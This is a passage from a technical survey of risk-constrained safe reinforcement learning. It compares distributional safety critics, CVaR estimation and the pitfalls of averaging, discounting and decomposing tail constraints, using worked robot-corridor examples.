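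$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,c + \gamma Q'\,],$$

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[(c + \gamma Q')^2\big] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'^2] - Q(s,a)^2 .$$

The first and last terms of the second line together are the variance of $c + \gamma Q'$, so the line is Sobel's 1982 formula with a random next action added. At the robot's dock, it splits the variance as before, with 25 coming from the difference in $Q'$ between the two routes and 800 from the average of $\sigma'^2$.

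To train the critic, Yang and colleagues treat its current output and the target as two Gaussians and reduce the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them. For single numbers this has a simple form:

$$W_2^2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2 ,$$

where $m_1, m_2$ are the means and $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ the standard deviations. One network learns the mean and another the variance.

The second term is a problem when an agent learns from one sampled outcome at a time. On the shortcut, a slip gives a variance target of $100^2 - 20^2 = 9{,}600$, and no slip gives $0 - 20^2 = -400$. These average to the correct 1,600, but the loss compares standard deviations, and $-400$ has no real square root. If the program raises negative targets to zero, the learned standard deviation converges to the average of the roots, $0.2 \times \sqrt{9{,}600}$, or about 19.6 instead of 40. The equations in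 the papers avoid this because their targets average over all possible next states, which an agent learning from samples cannot do.

Suppose, though, that the critic has learned the mean and standard deviation perfectly. The CVaR of a Gaussian then has a closed form:

$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma(s,a).$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its quantile function. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is about 1.755. For the shortcut, whose cost has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40, the formula gives 90.2, but the true CVaR is 100.

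*Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) warns that the Gaussian can underestimate the tail even when its mean and standard deviation are correct. It can also overestimate the tail. For the same shortcut, the formula gives a CVaR of 51.9 at level 0.5, where the true value is 40, and about 127 at level 0.01, where the true value is 100. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and they can be large. For the 90-and-10 policy, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, the formula gives 62.7 at level 0.1 instead of 100. No distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a higher CVaR at that level, so the formula underestimates most for the kind of rare accident that a tail constraint is meant to catch.

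Tang and colleagues print the factor as $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which is correct for level $\Phi(\alpha)$, not level $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, $\Phi(\alpha)$ runs only from 0.5 to 0.84, so even the most cautious setting would average over the worst half of outcomes. This may be only a misprint, but anyone implementing the method should check the factor. The version in Yang and colleagues' papers is correct.

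### The quantile critic

A quantile critic estimates the distribution of future cost without assuming its shape. In the second version of WCSAC, Yang and colleagues use an implicit quantile network, a design from earlier work on rewards. The network takes a state, an action and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and outputs $C_\tau(s,a)$, an estimate of the $\tau$-quantile of discounted future cost. Because $\tau$ is an input, a single network can estimate any quantile.

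The training data contain sampled targets rather than quantiles, so the network is trained with an asymmetric loss. For $\tau = 0.9$, the loss pulls the estimate up with weight 0.9 when a target lies above it and down with weight 0.1 when a target lies below it. The pulls balance when nine targets in ten lie below the estimate, which is the definition of the 0.9-quantile.

Each training step draws levels $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ for the current state and action, and levels $\tau'_1,\dots,\tau'_{N'}$ for the next state and an action freshly sampled from the current policy. Every pair of levels gives a temporal-difference error, the gap between a one-step target and the current estimate:

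$$\delta_{ij} = c + \gamma\, C_{\tau'_j}(s',a') - C_{\tau_i}(s,a).$$

The quantile Huber loss for this error is

$$\rho_{\tau}^{\kappa}(\delta) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}\big|\,\frac{L_\kappa(\delta)}{\kappa}, \qquad L_\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\delta^2 & |\delta|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\big(|\delta|-\tfrac12\kappa\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}$ is one when the error is negative and zero otherwise. The first factor supplies the asymmetry. The second makes the loss quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold $\kappa$, which smooths the corner at zero and makes training easier.

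As an example of one update, suppose a robot touches a hazard, so $c = 1$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 1$. The critic's two sampled quantiles for the next state and action are 10 and 40, so the targets are $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$ and $1 + 0.99 \times 40 = 40.6$. For the current state and action, the critic's estimates are 20 at level 0.5 and 30 at level 0.9.

| Level | Current estimate | Errors | Pulls | Average pull | New estimate |
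|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | −9.1, +20.6 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 30 | −19.1, +10.6 | −0.1, +0.9 | +0.4 | 30.4 |

The new estimates assume a step size of one and a separate table entry for each quantile. In a neural network, the same update would also shift the estimates for other quantile levels, states and actions. The median doesn't change because one target lies on each side of it. The 0.9-quantile also has one target on each side, but it rises because a target above it has nine times the weight of one below.

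Beyond the threshold $\kappa$, the gradient no longer grows with the size of the error, so a target 1,000 above the estimate moves it no more than a target 10 above it. A single extreme episode therefore cannot badly distort the critic's estimates, but the upper quantiles need many samples to reflect a rare, very high cost.

To estimate the CVaR, the algorithm draws $K$ levels uniformly from the top fraction $\alpha$ and averages the critic's outputs:

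$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\tilde\tau_k}(s,a), \qquad \tilde\tau_k \sim \mathcal{U}[1-\alpha,\,1].$$

For the shortcut, every quantile above level 0.8 is 100, so a perfect quantile critic gives a CVaR of exactly 100 at level 0.1. Averaging quantiles follows the integral definition of CVaR, so it also works when many costs are exactly zero.

Some critics use a fixed set of quantiles instead. Tetteh and Fleming use 32 in one experiment. If these are at the midpoints of 32 equal probability intervals, as is usual, the highest is at level 0.984, and an outcome rarer than about one in 64 does not show up. Suppose an action has zero cost unless a motor fault occurs, which has probability 0.01 and a cost of 200. The true CVaR at level 0.1 is 20, but all 32 quantiles are zero. An implicit quantile network can represent such an event in principle, but fewer than 2 percent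 of its randomly sampled levels fall in the range where the event would appear.

### From the critic to the policy

Tang and colleagues explain why the actor and critic have to learn together. A critic trained for an ordinary policy predicts the cost of an action when that policy chooses every later one. If the agent instead picks the action with the lowest predicted tail cost in each state, its later actions change too, and the critic's predictions no longer apply.

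WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The actor reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q^r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\big].$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer (a store of past steps), $Q^r$ is the expected discounted return, $\beta$ sets the weight given to randomness, and $\lambda$ is the safety multiplier. An action becomes more likely if it has a high expected return or a low predicted tail cost.

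Suppose the shortcut earns 5 more in reward than the detour and $\lambda = 0.2$. With a mean constraint, the penalties are $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ for the shortcut and $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ for the detour, so the shortcut is still better by 3. With the CVaR at level 0.1, the penalties are 20 and 2, so the shortcut is worse by 13. The actor now learns to avoid the slippery floor, even though the multiplier is the same.

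The multiplier has a loss of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\lambda\,\big(\bar d - \Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\bar d$ is the budget after conversion to discounted cost. Reducing this loss raises $\lambda$ when the average predicted CVaR is above $\bar d$ and lowers it otherwise. Yang and colleagues usually give the multiplier a higher learning rate than the networks, so that safety pressure builds up quickly.

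The algorithm is a loop in which the agent acts and stores each step in the buffer, then draws a random batch of stored steps to update the reward critics, the cost critic, the actor and the two weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Slowly moving copies of the critics supply the targets, so the critics' latest changes have little immediate effect on the targets.

At $\alpha = 1$, the Gaussian factor is zero and $\Gamma_1(s,a) = Q(s,a)$. The critic still learns a variance, but it does not affect the actor or the multiplier. WCSAC therefore reduces to SAC-Lagrangian, the version of soft actor-critic that constrains the mean. With the quantile critic, $\alpha = 1$ averages over all levels, which also gives the mean, though the critic learns it by a different rule.

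Yang and colleagues' formal constraint applies at every state and action the policy meets. The single multiplier enforces less because it responds only to an average, so many harmless states can offset a few dangerous ones. In the corridor, it would respond to the average of 55 rather than to 100. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) similarly criticize WCSAC for constraining the expectation of a risk measure rather than the risk of the cost-return itself.

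### Errors in the critic

A quantile critic avoids the error of assuming a Gaussian shape, but smoothing its loss biases the estimates. For a fixed target distribution, the estimate settles within $\kappa$ of the true quantile. On the shortcut with $\kappa = 1$, the threshold Yang and colleagues use in Safety Gym, the estimate of the 0.9-quantile settles at 99.6 instead of 100. With $\kappa = 100$, all errors fall in the quadratic region of the loss, and the estimate settles at 69. Even a small bias can accumulate, because each target contains the critic's own estimate for the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the accumulated bias can reach 100 times the one-step bias in the worst case. Yang and colleagues mention a known correction but leave its effect and the size of the bias to later work.

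Tail estimates are also more sensitive to error than means. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root-mean-square error over all quantiles is $\epsilon$, the error in the CVaR is at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$. If $\epsilon$ is 2, the CVaR could therefore be off by as much as 2.8 at level 0.5 and 6.3 at level 0.1. Subtracting this bound from the budget would provide a safety margin, but calculating it requires knowing $\epsilon$, and hence the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues leave the budget unchanged and argue that $\epsilon$ is small because the quantile Huber loss falls quickly during training. This is weak evidence because the targets in the loss come from the critic itself, so the loss can be small when the critic's predictions are consistent with each other but wrong. If costs are rare, a critic that predicts zero everywhere will also have a small loss.

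The critic can learn from old data. Most steps in the replay buffer come from earlier policies, but the immediate cost and next state depend only on the state and action, and the algorithm samples the next action from the current policy. The one-step target is therefore valid whichever policy chose the original action. However, the critic may have few examples of the states that the current policy visits.

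The multiplier is more sensitive to which states are in the buffer, because it averages $\Gamma_\alpha$ over them. If an early, unsafe policy filled the buffer with states close to hazards, $\lambda$ may remain high after the robot has learned to avoid them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, the constraint should apply to starting states. They justify using buffer states instead when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and report that this also works well in other cases.

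The way an algorithm selects training data can also bias the critic. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training batch from the 10 percent of stored steps with the highest immediate cost, so that the critic sees more high-cost examples. If the cost depends on where the agent lands, this makes accidents look more common than they are. In the corridor, the top 10 percent are exactly the slips. Unless the loss corrects for the selection, slips would make up 52 percent of the shortcut examples instead of 20 percent, and the critic would predict a mean cost of 52 instead of 20. The bias should be much smaller in most navigation tasks, where the dynamics add little randomness within an episode. It is also a cautious bias, because the critic overestimates cost.

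### Discounted cost and episode cost

Even a perfect critic predicts discounted cost from the present state onwards, not the undiscounted episode cost that the budget limits. Yang and colleagues convert the budget by assuming that cost accrues evenly. For an episode of the maximum length $T$, the converted budget is

$$\bar d = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{(1-\gamma)\,T}.$$

With $d = 25$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this gives $\bar d = 2.5$. Yang and colleagues note that real costs do not accrue evenly and often begin only partway through the episode. Measured from the start, 25 violations spread evenly over the episode have a discounted cost of about 2.5. If they occur on consecutive steps, the discounted cost is 22.2 when they begin at the first step and 0.15 when they begin at step 500.

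Discounting gives late violations little weight, but for the mean, averaging over states from the whole episode largely corrects this, since a late violation counts heavily in the states just before it. The tail is harder to correct. Suppose a policy always incurs exactly 25 violations in a row, starting at a random time. Every episode costs 25, so the CVaR is also 25, which equals the budget. From the starting state, the mean discounted cost is 2.3, which is within the converted budget. But the discounted CVaR at level 0.1 is about 14, because discounting turns differences in timing into differences in cost. A constraint on the discounted CVaR would therefore reject this policy, even though its undiscounted CVaR meets the budget.

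The opposite mistake is also possible. If one episode in ten contains 100 consecutive violations starting at step 500, and the others contain none, the true CVaR at level 0.1 is 100. The discounted CVaR, measured from the start of the episode, is only 0.42, which is below 2.5.

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), the algorithm of Keswani and colleagues, avoids the conversion for the multiplier. It has an implicit quantile cost critic like WCSAC's, and its actor uses the critic's discounted CVaR in the same way. But it keeps a window of recent undiscounted episode costs and updates the multiplier by

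$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha[\text{recent episodes}] - d)\big),$$

with $\eta$ as the step size. If the critic underestimates the tail, as may happen early in training, WCSAC's multiplier stays too low, whereas SL-SAC's still rises when expensive episodes occur. The critic's remaining job is to show the actor which actions to avoid, and there the discounting remains. (SL-SAC also trains several reward critics with added noise. The same noise made the cost critic unstable, so that critic uses an ordinary optimiser.)

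The drawback is a noisier signal. Tetteh and Fleming test a multiplier that responds to the last ten training episodes, and at level 0.1 the CVaR of ten episodes is the cost of the worst one. For the 90-and-10 policy, a window of ten contains no high-cost episode 35 percent of the time. The measured CVaR is then zero, and otherwise it is 100. A longer window would give a steadier estimate, but it would include more episodes from policies that the agent has abandoned.

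### Other ways to build the constraint

In Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning, Zhang and Weng train a critic that takes only the state as input, because a distribution that depends on the state alone is easier to learn. The critic's output therefore includes the randomness of the current action. They connect the actor to the critic network to compute how a change in the policy would affect the risk. Instead of using a multiplier, they add $\ln(d - \rho)/\eta$ to the objective, where $\rho$ is the risk measure and $\eta$ is now a fixed setting. This term falls towards minus infinity as the risk approaches the budget $d$. It is undefined beyond the budget, so training has to begin with a safe policy, such as one that stands still. Under the conditions of their theorem, the term would lower the objective by at most $1/\eta$ per constraint if the algorithm could solve the resulting problem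 exactly.

Kim and colleagues are more concerned with the bias of one-step targets, which depend heavily on the critic's estimates. Their safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) also uses targets that add up the recorded costs of several steps before relying on the critic, and it mixes targets of different lengths. Longer targets have less bias but more variance. They also depend on later actions that an older policy chose, so each target needs a correction for how likely the current policy is to choose those actions compared with the older one. If the current policy is twice as likely to choose each of three later actions, the target gets eight times the weight.

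SDAC then reduces its learned quantiles to a mean and a standard deviation, taken over the starting state and first action, and puts them into the Gaussian formula. This accounts for the policy's first action but discards the shape of the distribution. Kim and colleagues concede that the result is not a coherent risk measure, so it can break basic rules of consistency. For example, a cost of 100 in every episode scores 100 at level 0.1. If the cost drops to zero in one episode in five, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation 40, and the score rises to 150, although no episode's cost has increased.

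We can use the corridor to compare what each method would check against the budget. The figures below assume perfect estimates, no discounting and $\alpha = 0.1$. The true CVaR of the robot's episodes is 100.

| Method | Quantity compared with the budget | Value in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, Gaussian critic (Yang and colleagues) | Gaussian CVaR of each action, averaged over the policy's choices | 50.1 |
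| WCSAC, quantile critic (Yang and colleagues) | CVaR of each action, averaged over the policy's choices | 55 |
| SDAC (Kim and colleagues) | Gaussian formula with the overall mean and standard deviation | 65.4 |
| Safe Distributional RL (Zhang and Weng) | CVaR from the starting state | 100 |
| SL-SAC (Keswani and colleagues) | CVaR of recorded episodes, with a long window | 100 |

With a budget of 60, both the Gaussian and quantile versions of WCSAC would let the robot keep choosing its route by coin toss. The quantile critic's cost estimate is only 5 higher than the Gaussian critic's, because most of the shortfall comes from averaging over the robot's choice of route.

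## Why constraining the tail is a different optimisation problem

Algorithms for the standard CMDP rely on a convenient property of expected cost. To calculate it, one only needs to know how often, on average, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure. If $\rho(s,a)$ is the expected number of steps per episode on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\bar c(s,a)$ is the expected cost of one such step, then the expected undiscounted cost-return is

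$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,\bar c(s,a).$$

Both this and the expected return are linear in $\rho$. The occupancy measures that policies can produce form a convex set, because tossing a coin before each episode to choose between two policies gives the average of their occupancy measures. With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

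### Two coins

The distribution of the cost-return has no such formula. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at each step the agent takes a safe action with cost 0 or a risky action with cost 1. One policy chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step. Its cost-return has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and its CVaR at level 0.1 is about 59. Another policy tosses the coin once, at the start, and repeats the chosen action for the whole episode. Its cost-return is either 0 or 100, so the mean is again 50, but the standard deviation is 50 and the CVaR is 100.

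Both policies take the risky action with probability 1/2 at every step, so they have the same occupancy measure. With a budget of 60, however, the policy that tosses a coin at every step is tail-safe, while the other is far from tail-safe. No calculation based only on the occupancy measure can distinguish them.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, recall the textbook result that two memoryless policies, which look only at the current state, must be the same if they have the same occupancy measure. This does not contradict the one-coin example, because the one-coin policy has to remember its toss. Among memoryless policies in a known environment, the occupancy measure determines the policy and therefore the cost distribution, but the CVaR is still not linear in the occupancy measure. Requiring policies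 to be memoryless is also a more serious restriction under a tail constraint than under a mean constraint.

### Memory of past cost

Suppose an episode begins with an unavoidable cost of 0 or 40, with equal probability. The agent then chooses between option A, which costs 30 for certain, and option B, which costs 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The aim is to minimise the CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average cost over the worse half of episodes.

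| Rule | Possible cost-returns (probability) | Mean | CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 30 (0.5), 70 (0.5) | 50 | 70 |
| Always B | 0 (0.4), 40 (0.4), 100 (0.1), 140 (0.1) | 40 | 72 |
| A after 0, B after 40 | 30 (0.5), 40 (0.4), 140 (0.1) | 45 | 60 |
| B after 0, A after 40 | 0 (0.4), 70 (0.5), 100 (0.1) | 45 | 76 |

An agent that minimises the mean would always choose B and could ignore the first cost, which adds the same amount to either option. To minimise the CVaR, the agent has to take the first cost into account. If it ignores the first cost and chooses A with probability $p$, the CVaR is $72 - 2p$, which is never below 70. The two rules that use the first cost both choose A half the time. If the state does not include the first cost, they have the same occupancy measure, yet one has the lowest CVaR in the table and the other has the highest.

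Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold form of CVaR explains the result:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-t)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $(C-t)^+$ is the amount by which the cost-return exceeds a threshold $t$, or zero if it does not. The value at risk is always one of the best thresholds. With $t$ fixed, the expected excess is an ordinary expectation, and the agent only has to keep it low.

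Take $t = 40$. If the first cost was 0, option A brings the total to 30, with no excess, while option B leads to an excess of 60 with probability 0.2, or 12 on average. If the first cost was 40, the total is already at the threshold, so all further cost is excess. Option A then adds 30 and option B adds 20 on average. The best choices are therefore A after 0 and B after 40. The expected excess is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 20 = 10$, and the threshold form gives $40 + 2 \times 10 = 60$. No other threshold gives less than 60, though any threshold from 30 to 40 gives the same value.

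The agent does not need its whole history for this. It needs one extra number, the allowance $z$, which starts at $t$ and falls by the cost of each step. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, prove that minimising the CVaR of discounted cost reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with an enlarged state of this kind (average value at risk is another name for CVaR). Without discounting, the recursion runs backwards from the end of the episode:

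$$W_T(s,z) = (-z)^+, \qquad W_k(s,z) = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[W_{k+1}(S',\, z - c_k)\mid s,a\big].$$

$W_k(s,z)$ is the lowest expected excess that the agent can still achieve from state $s$ at step $k$ with allowance $z$. The lowest CVaR is then the minimum over $t$ of $t + \mathbb{E}[W_0(s_0,t)]/\alpha$. For a fixed threshold $t$, the problem becomes linear again, because the expected excess is linear in how often the agent visits each pair of state and allowance.

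Many researchers have considered enlarging the state inefficient in practice because the allowance is continuous even when the original problem has finitely many states, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. This matters less when the cost is a count of violations. An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of zero or one at each step has at most 1,001 possible totals, and a neural network needs only one more input for the allowance.

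The search for the threshold is harder to do well. In the example, if $t$ lies between 52.5 and 70, always choosing A gives the lowest expected excess, and the expression in the threshold form equals 70 throughout. A program that started at $t = 60$ and followed the slope would stop there, at a CVaR of 70, because the slope is zero.

An algorithm can also use the threshold form without the enlarged state. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses it to constrain the lower tail of the whole episode's discounted return, with a policy that sees only the current state. In the cost example, such a policy could at best reach 70, unless its observations revealed the first cost.

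### One CVaR per episode or one per step

Static CVaR, the version used so far, applies the measure once, to the total cost of the episode. Nested CVaR applies it at every step, working backwards. It takes the CVaR of the cost at the last step, then treats the result as a known cost when taking the CVaR at the step before, and so on back to the start.

In the two-stage example at level 0.5, the CVaR is 30 for option A and 40 for option B. A nested criterion therefore selects A whatever the first cost was, since adding 40 to both options does not change which is lower. The agent needs no memory and can plan backwards, but always choosing A gives a static CVaR of 70, when 60 was possible. Nested and static values can also differ for the same rule. "A after 0, B after 40" has a nested value of 80 and a static value of 60, while "B after 0, A after 40" has a nested value of 70 and a static value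 of 76.

The nested criterion becomes extremely pessimistic over many steps. For the policy that tosses a coin at each of 100 steps, static CVaR at level 0.5 is about 54. Nested CVaR at the same level is 100, because it takes the worse half of every toss, which gives the cost of an episode in which all 100 tosses go badly. A nested limit at level 0.5 is therefore much stricter than a limit on the average cost of the worse half of episodes.

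Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent may later want to abandon the plan that was best at the start. The best plan in the example calls for B after a cost of 40. If the agent then applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the cost still to come, B has a CVaR of 40 and A has a CVaR of 30, so it switches to A. An agent that always reconsiders in this way always chooses A, and its CVaR over complete episodes rises from 60 to 70. This happens because the level 0.5 originally referred to all episodes. Once the first cost is known to be 40, the agent is already in the worse half, so the original aim depends on the average over everything that can follow. Keeping the threshold and the allowance avoids the inconsistency, because an agent that minimises expected excess over a fixed threshold has no reason to change its plan. Bäuerle and Ott likewise say in their abstract that they give a time-consistent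 interpretation of the static criterion.

In another variant, Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the reward of a single step, drawn at random from the discounted occupancy measure, so steps from all times and all episodes are pooled. They argue that this captures risk at each stage better than a measure of the total does. Because the resulting risk depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure, the problem keeps much of the structure of the standard CMDP, and the two coin-tossing policies get identical scores.

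When each step costs either zero or one, the variant is equivalent to a constraint on the mean. If a fraction $q$ of the pooled steps are violations, the CVaR of a single step's cost at level $\alpha$ is $q/\alpha$, or 1 if $q$ exceeds $\alpha$. Limiting this CVaR to a value $b$ below 1 is the same as limiting the average violation rate to $\alpha b$. Lee and colleagues' navigation experiments have costs of this kind. Their locomotion experiments constrain speed instead, so the CVaR does distinguish a robot that slightly exceeds the limit from one that greatly exceeds it.

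### Splitting the level between branches

There is another way to plan for static CVaR, which carries the risk level from step to step instead of the allowance. Suppose that the first random event leads to branch $s$ with probability $p_s$. For a fixed policy,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\zeta}\ \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(C \mid s),$$

where $\zeta_s$ is the share of the tail that comes from branch $s$. The shares must add up to 1 and no level may exceed 1. For the best rule in the two-stage example, the entire tail comes from the branch with a first cost of 40. That branch therefore has a level of $0.5 \times 1/0.5 = 1$, which means a plain average, and the average is 60. The formula is attractive for computation because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an accumulated cost can be any size.

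In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a method for finding the best policy, and many later papers built on it. The method finds the best action for every branch and every level, and only then maximises over the shares. In the two-stage example, this gives the correct answer, 60. Hau and colleagues prove that the method can fail on other problems, however finely it divides the levels.

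Their counterexample has a single decision. The costs given here are 100 minus the original rewards. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state, the agent can either gamble, with a 0.4 probability of a cost of 150 and otherwise no cost, or accept a certain cost of 100. In the other state, the cost is always 90. At level 0.5, the CVaR is 114 if the agent gambles and 100 if it accepts the certain cost, and mixing the two actions does not help. The best possible value is therefore 100, but the method returns 96.

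The error arises because the method lets the agent choose its action after the share of the tail is fixed. When the state with the choice receives more than 0.6 of the tail, its level is close to 1, and the gamble looks better because its mean is only 60. When the share is less than 0.6, paying looks better. If the action can change with the share in this way, the highest value is 96, at a share of exactly 0.6. A real agent has to commit to one action first, and the worst share for that action then determines its CVaR. With a budget of 98, the method would report that some policy meets the budget when none does.

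The formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues suggest this is why the mistake went unnoticed. Methods that track accumulated cost are also unaffected. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to what it calls the CVaR evaluation gap, the difference between the value the method assigns to a policy and the policy's actual static CVaR. In the counterexample, the gap is at least 4.

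### Almost-sure budgets

As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the highest cost-return that can occur. Limiting that value to $d$ gives an almost-sure budget, which requires an episode's cost-return to be at most $d$ with probability one.

Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022, aims for this kind of safety. In Tetteh and Fleming's implementation, the agent observes the fraction of the budget that remains. This fraction starts at 1, falls by $c_t/d$ at each step, and becomes negative once the episode has cost more than $d$. From then on, a penalty replaces the task reward. The fraction is the allowance from the two-stage example with the threshold fixed at $d$, divided by $d$. The threshold doesn't have to be searched for, because an episode stays within budget exactly when its excess over $d$ is zero.

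Whether any policy can meet an almost-sure budget depends on which outcomes are possible, and not on how likely they are. Let $M(s)$ be the lowest total that the agent can guarantee from state $s$, however the remaining random events turn out. In a problem with finitely many outcomes,

$$M(s) = \min_a\ \max_{(c,\,s')\ \text{possible after}\ (s,a)} \big[c + M(s')\big],$$

with $M = 0$ at the end of the episode. The budget is feasible if $M(s_0) \le d$ for every possible starting state. (As before, if time can run out, the state has to include the time left.) In the two-stage example, always choosing A guarantees a total of at most 70, and every other rule can lead to 100 or more. A budget of 65 is therefore feasible for the CVaR at level 0.5 but not almost surely.

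Random dynamics can make an almost-sure budget infeasible even when the chance of exceeding it is negligible. Suppose a robot has one chance in a thousand of an accident at each step, whatever it does, and each accident adds 1 to the cumulative cost. Over 1,000 steps, its mean cost is 1 and its CVaR at level 0.1 is about 3, far below a budget of 25. The almost-sure budget is still infeasible, because there is a chance, less than one in $10^{26}$, of 26 or more accidents.

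An algorithm that relies on penalties may not reveal that no policy can satisfy the constraint. If the penalty is finite, the agent weighs expected penalties against expected reward, and the outcome depends on the size of the penalty. When the finished policy exceeds its budget, an observer cannot tell whether training went wrong or no policy could have succeeded. CVaR at a positive level tolerates sufficiently rare accidents, which makes it a more realistic target when the dynamics are noisy, but it does not guarantee that each episode stays within budget.

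### Averaging over actions

In the slippery corridor with a fair coin toss, the average of the two routes' CVaRs at level 0.1 was 55, against 100 for complete episodes. The threshold form shows why such an average is never too high. Let $C_a$ be the cost-return after action $a$, and let $f_a(t) = t + \mathbb{E}[(C_a-t)^+]/\alpha$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \sum_a \pi(a)\, f_a(t)\ \ge\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\min_t f_a(t) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_a).$$

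All actions share one threshold on the left, while each action has its own on the right, so the right side cannot be higher. The average on the right takes the worst tenth of the shortcuts and the worst tenth of the detours, but the worst tenth of all episodes may consist entirely of shortcuts. The two sides are equal if the same threshold is best for every action, which includes the case where the policy always takes the same action.

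Now let the robot take the shortcut with probability $p$. The averaged CVaR is $100p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 90p$. As long as $p$ is at most 1/2, slips make up no more than a tenth of episodes. They account for $0.2p$ of the tail at a cost of 100 each, and detours at a cost of 10 fill the rest. The true CVaR is therefore

$$\frac{0.2p \times 100 + (0.1 - 0.2p)\times 10}{0.1} = 10 + 180p.$$

With a budget of 15, the averaged criterion allows a shortcut probability of up to 1/18. At 1/18, the true CVaR is 20, a third over budget. To keep the true CVaR within budget, the probability can be at most 1/36, half as large.

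The formal definition of safety from Yang and colleagues, which applies to every action separately, would forbid the shortcut completely, because its own CVaR is 100. WCSAC's multiplier enforces only the average. For the corridor, the three criteria lead to different policies:

| Criterion, with a budget of 15 | Highest shortcut probability | True CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every action within budget (Yang and colleagues' definition) | 0 | 10 |
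| Complete episodes within budget | 1/36 | 15 |
| Average over actions within budget (WCSAC's loss) | 1/18 | 20 |

The formal definition is stricter than a limit on complete episodes in the table's example, but not in general, because a policy that mixes two actions can exceed the budget even when each action is within it. Suppose that the robot slips on only one shortcut in a hundred. Each route then has a CVaR of 10, so with a budget of 10 every action satisfies the definition. If the robot chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin, the worst tenth of episodes consists of all the slips, which are 0.5 percent of episodes, and detours for the remaining 9.5 percent. The CVaR is then 14.5, which is over the budget.

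Methods that pool outcomes before they measure risk avoid this error. For a shortcut probability of 1/18, the SDAC formula from Kim and colleagues gives about 27.6. This overstates the true value of 20, but it would correctly reject the policy. Ying and colleagues prove a related inequality for returns. Averaging the return from each starting state and then measuring the tail of those averages gives a result that looks at least as good as the tail of the actual returns. Ying and colleagues constrain the actual returns, partly because an algorithm can observe them directly but must estimate the averages.

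### Hardness results

Variance is a simpler statistic for limiting the spread of cost, but using it leads to a computationally hard problem. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) show that it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a policy whose total reward has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. An algorithm that could decide this quickly in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

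Their proof turns a known puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle is to divide a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Half of the episodes end immediately with a total of zero. In the other half, the agent goes through the list and either adds each number to the total or subtracts it. The variance is zero only if these episodes also always end at zero. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the agent can reach zero by adding the first two and subtracting the third. For a long list of large numbers, finding a suitable choice may take impractically long.

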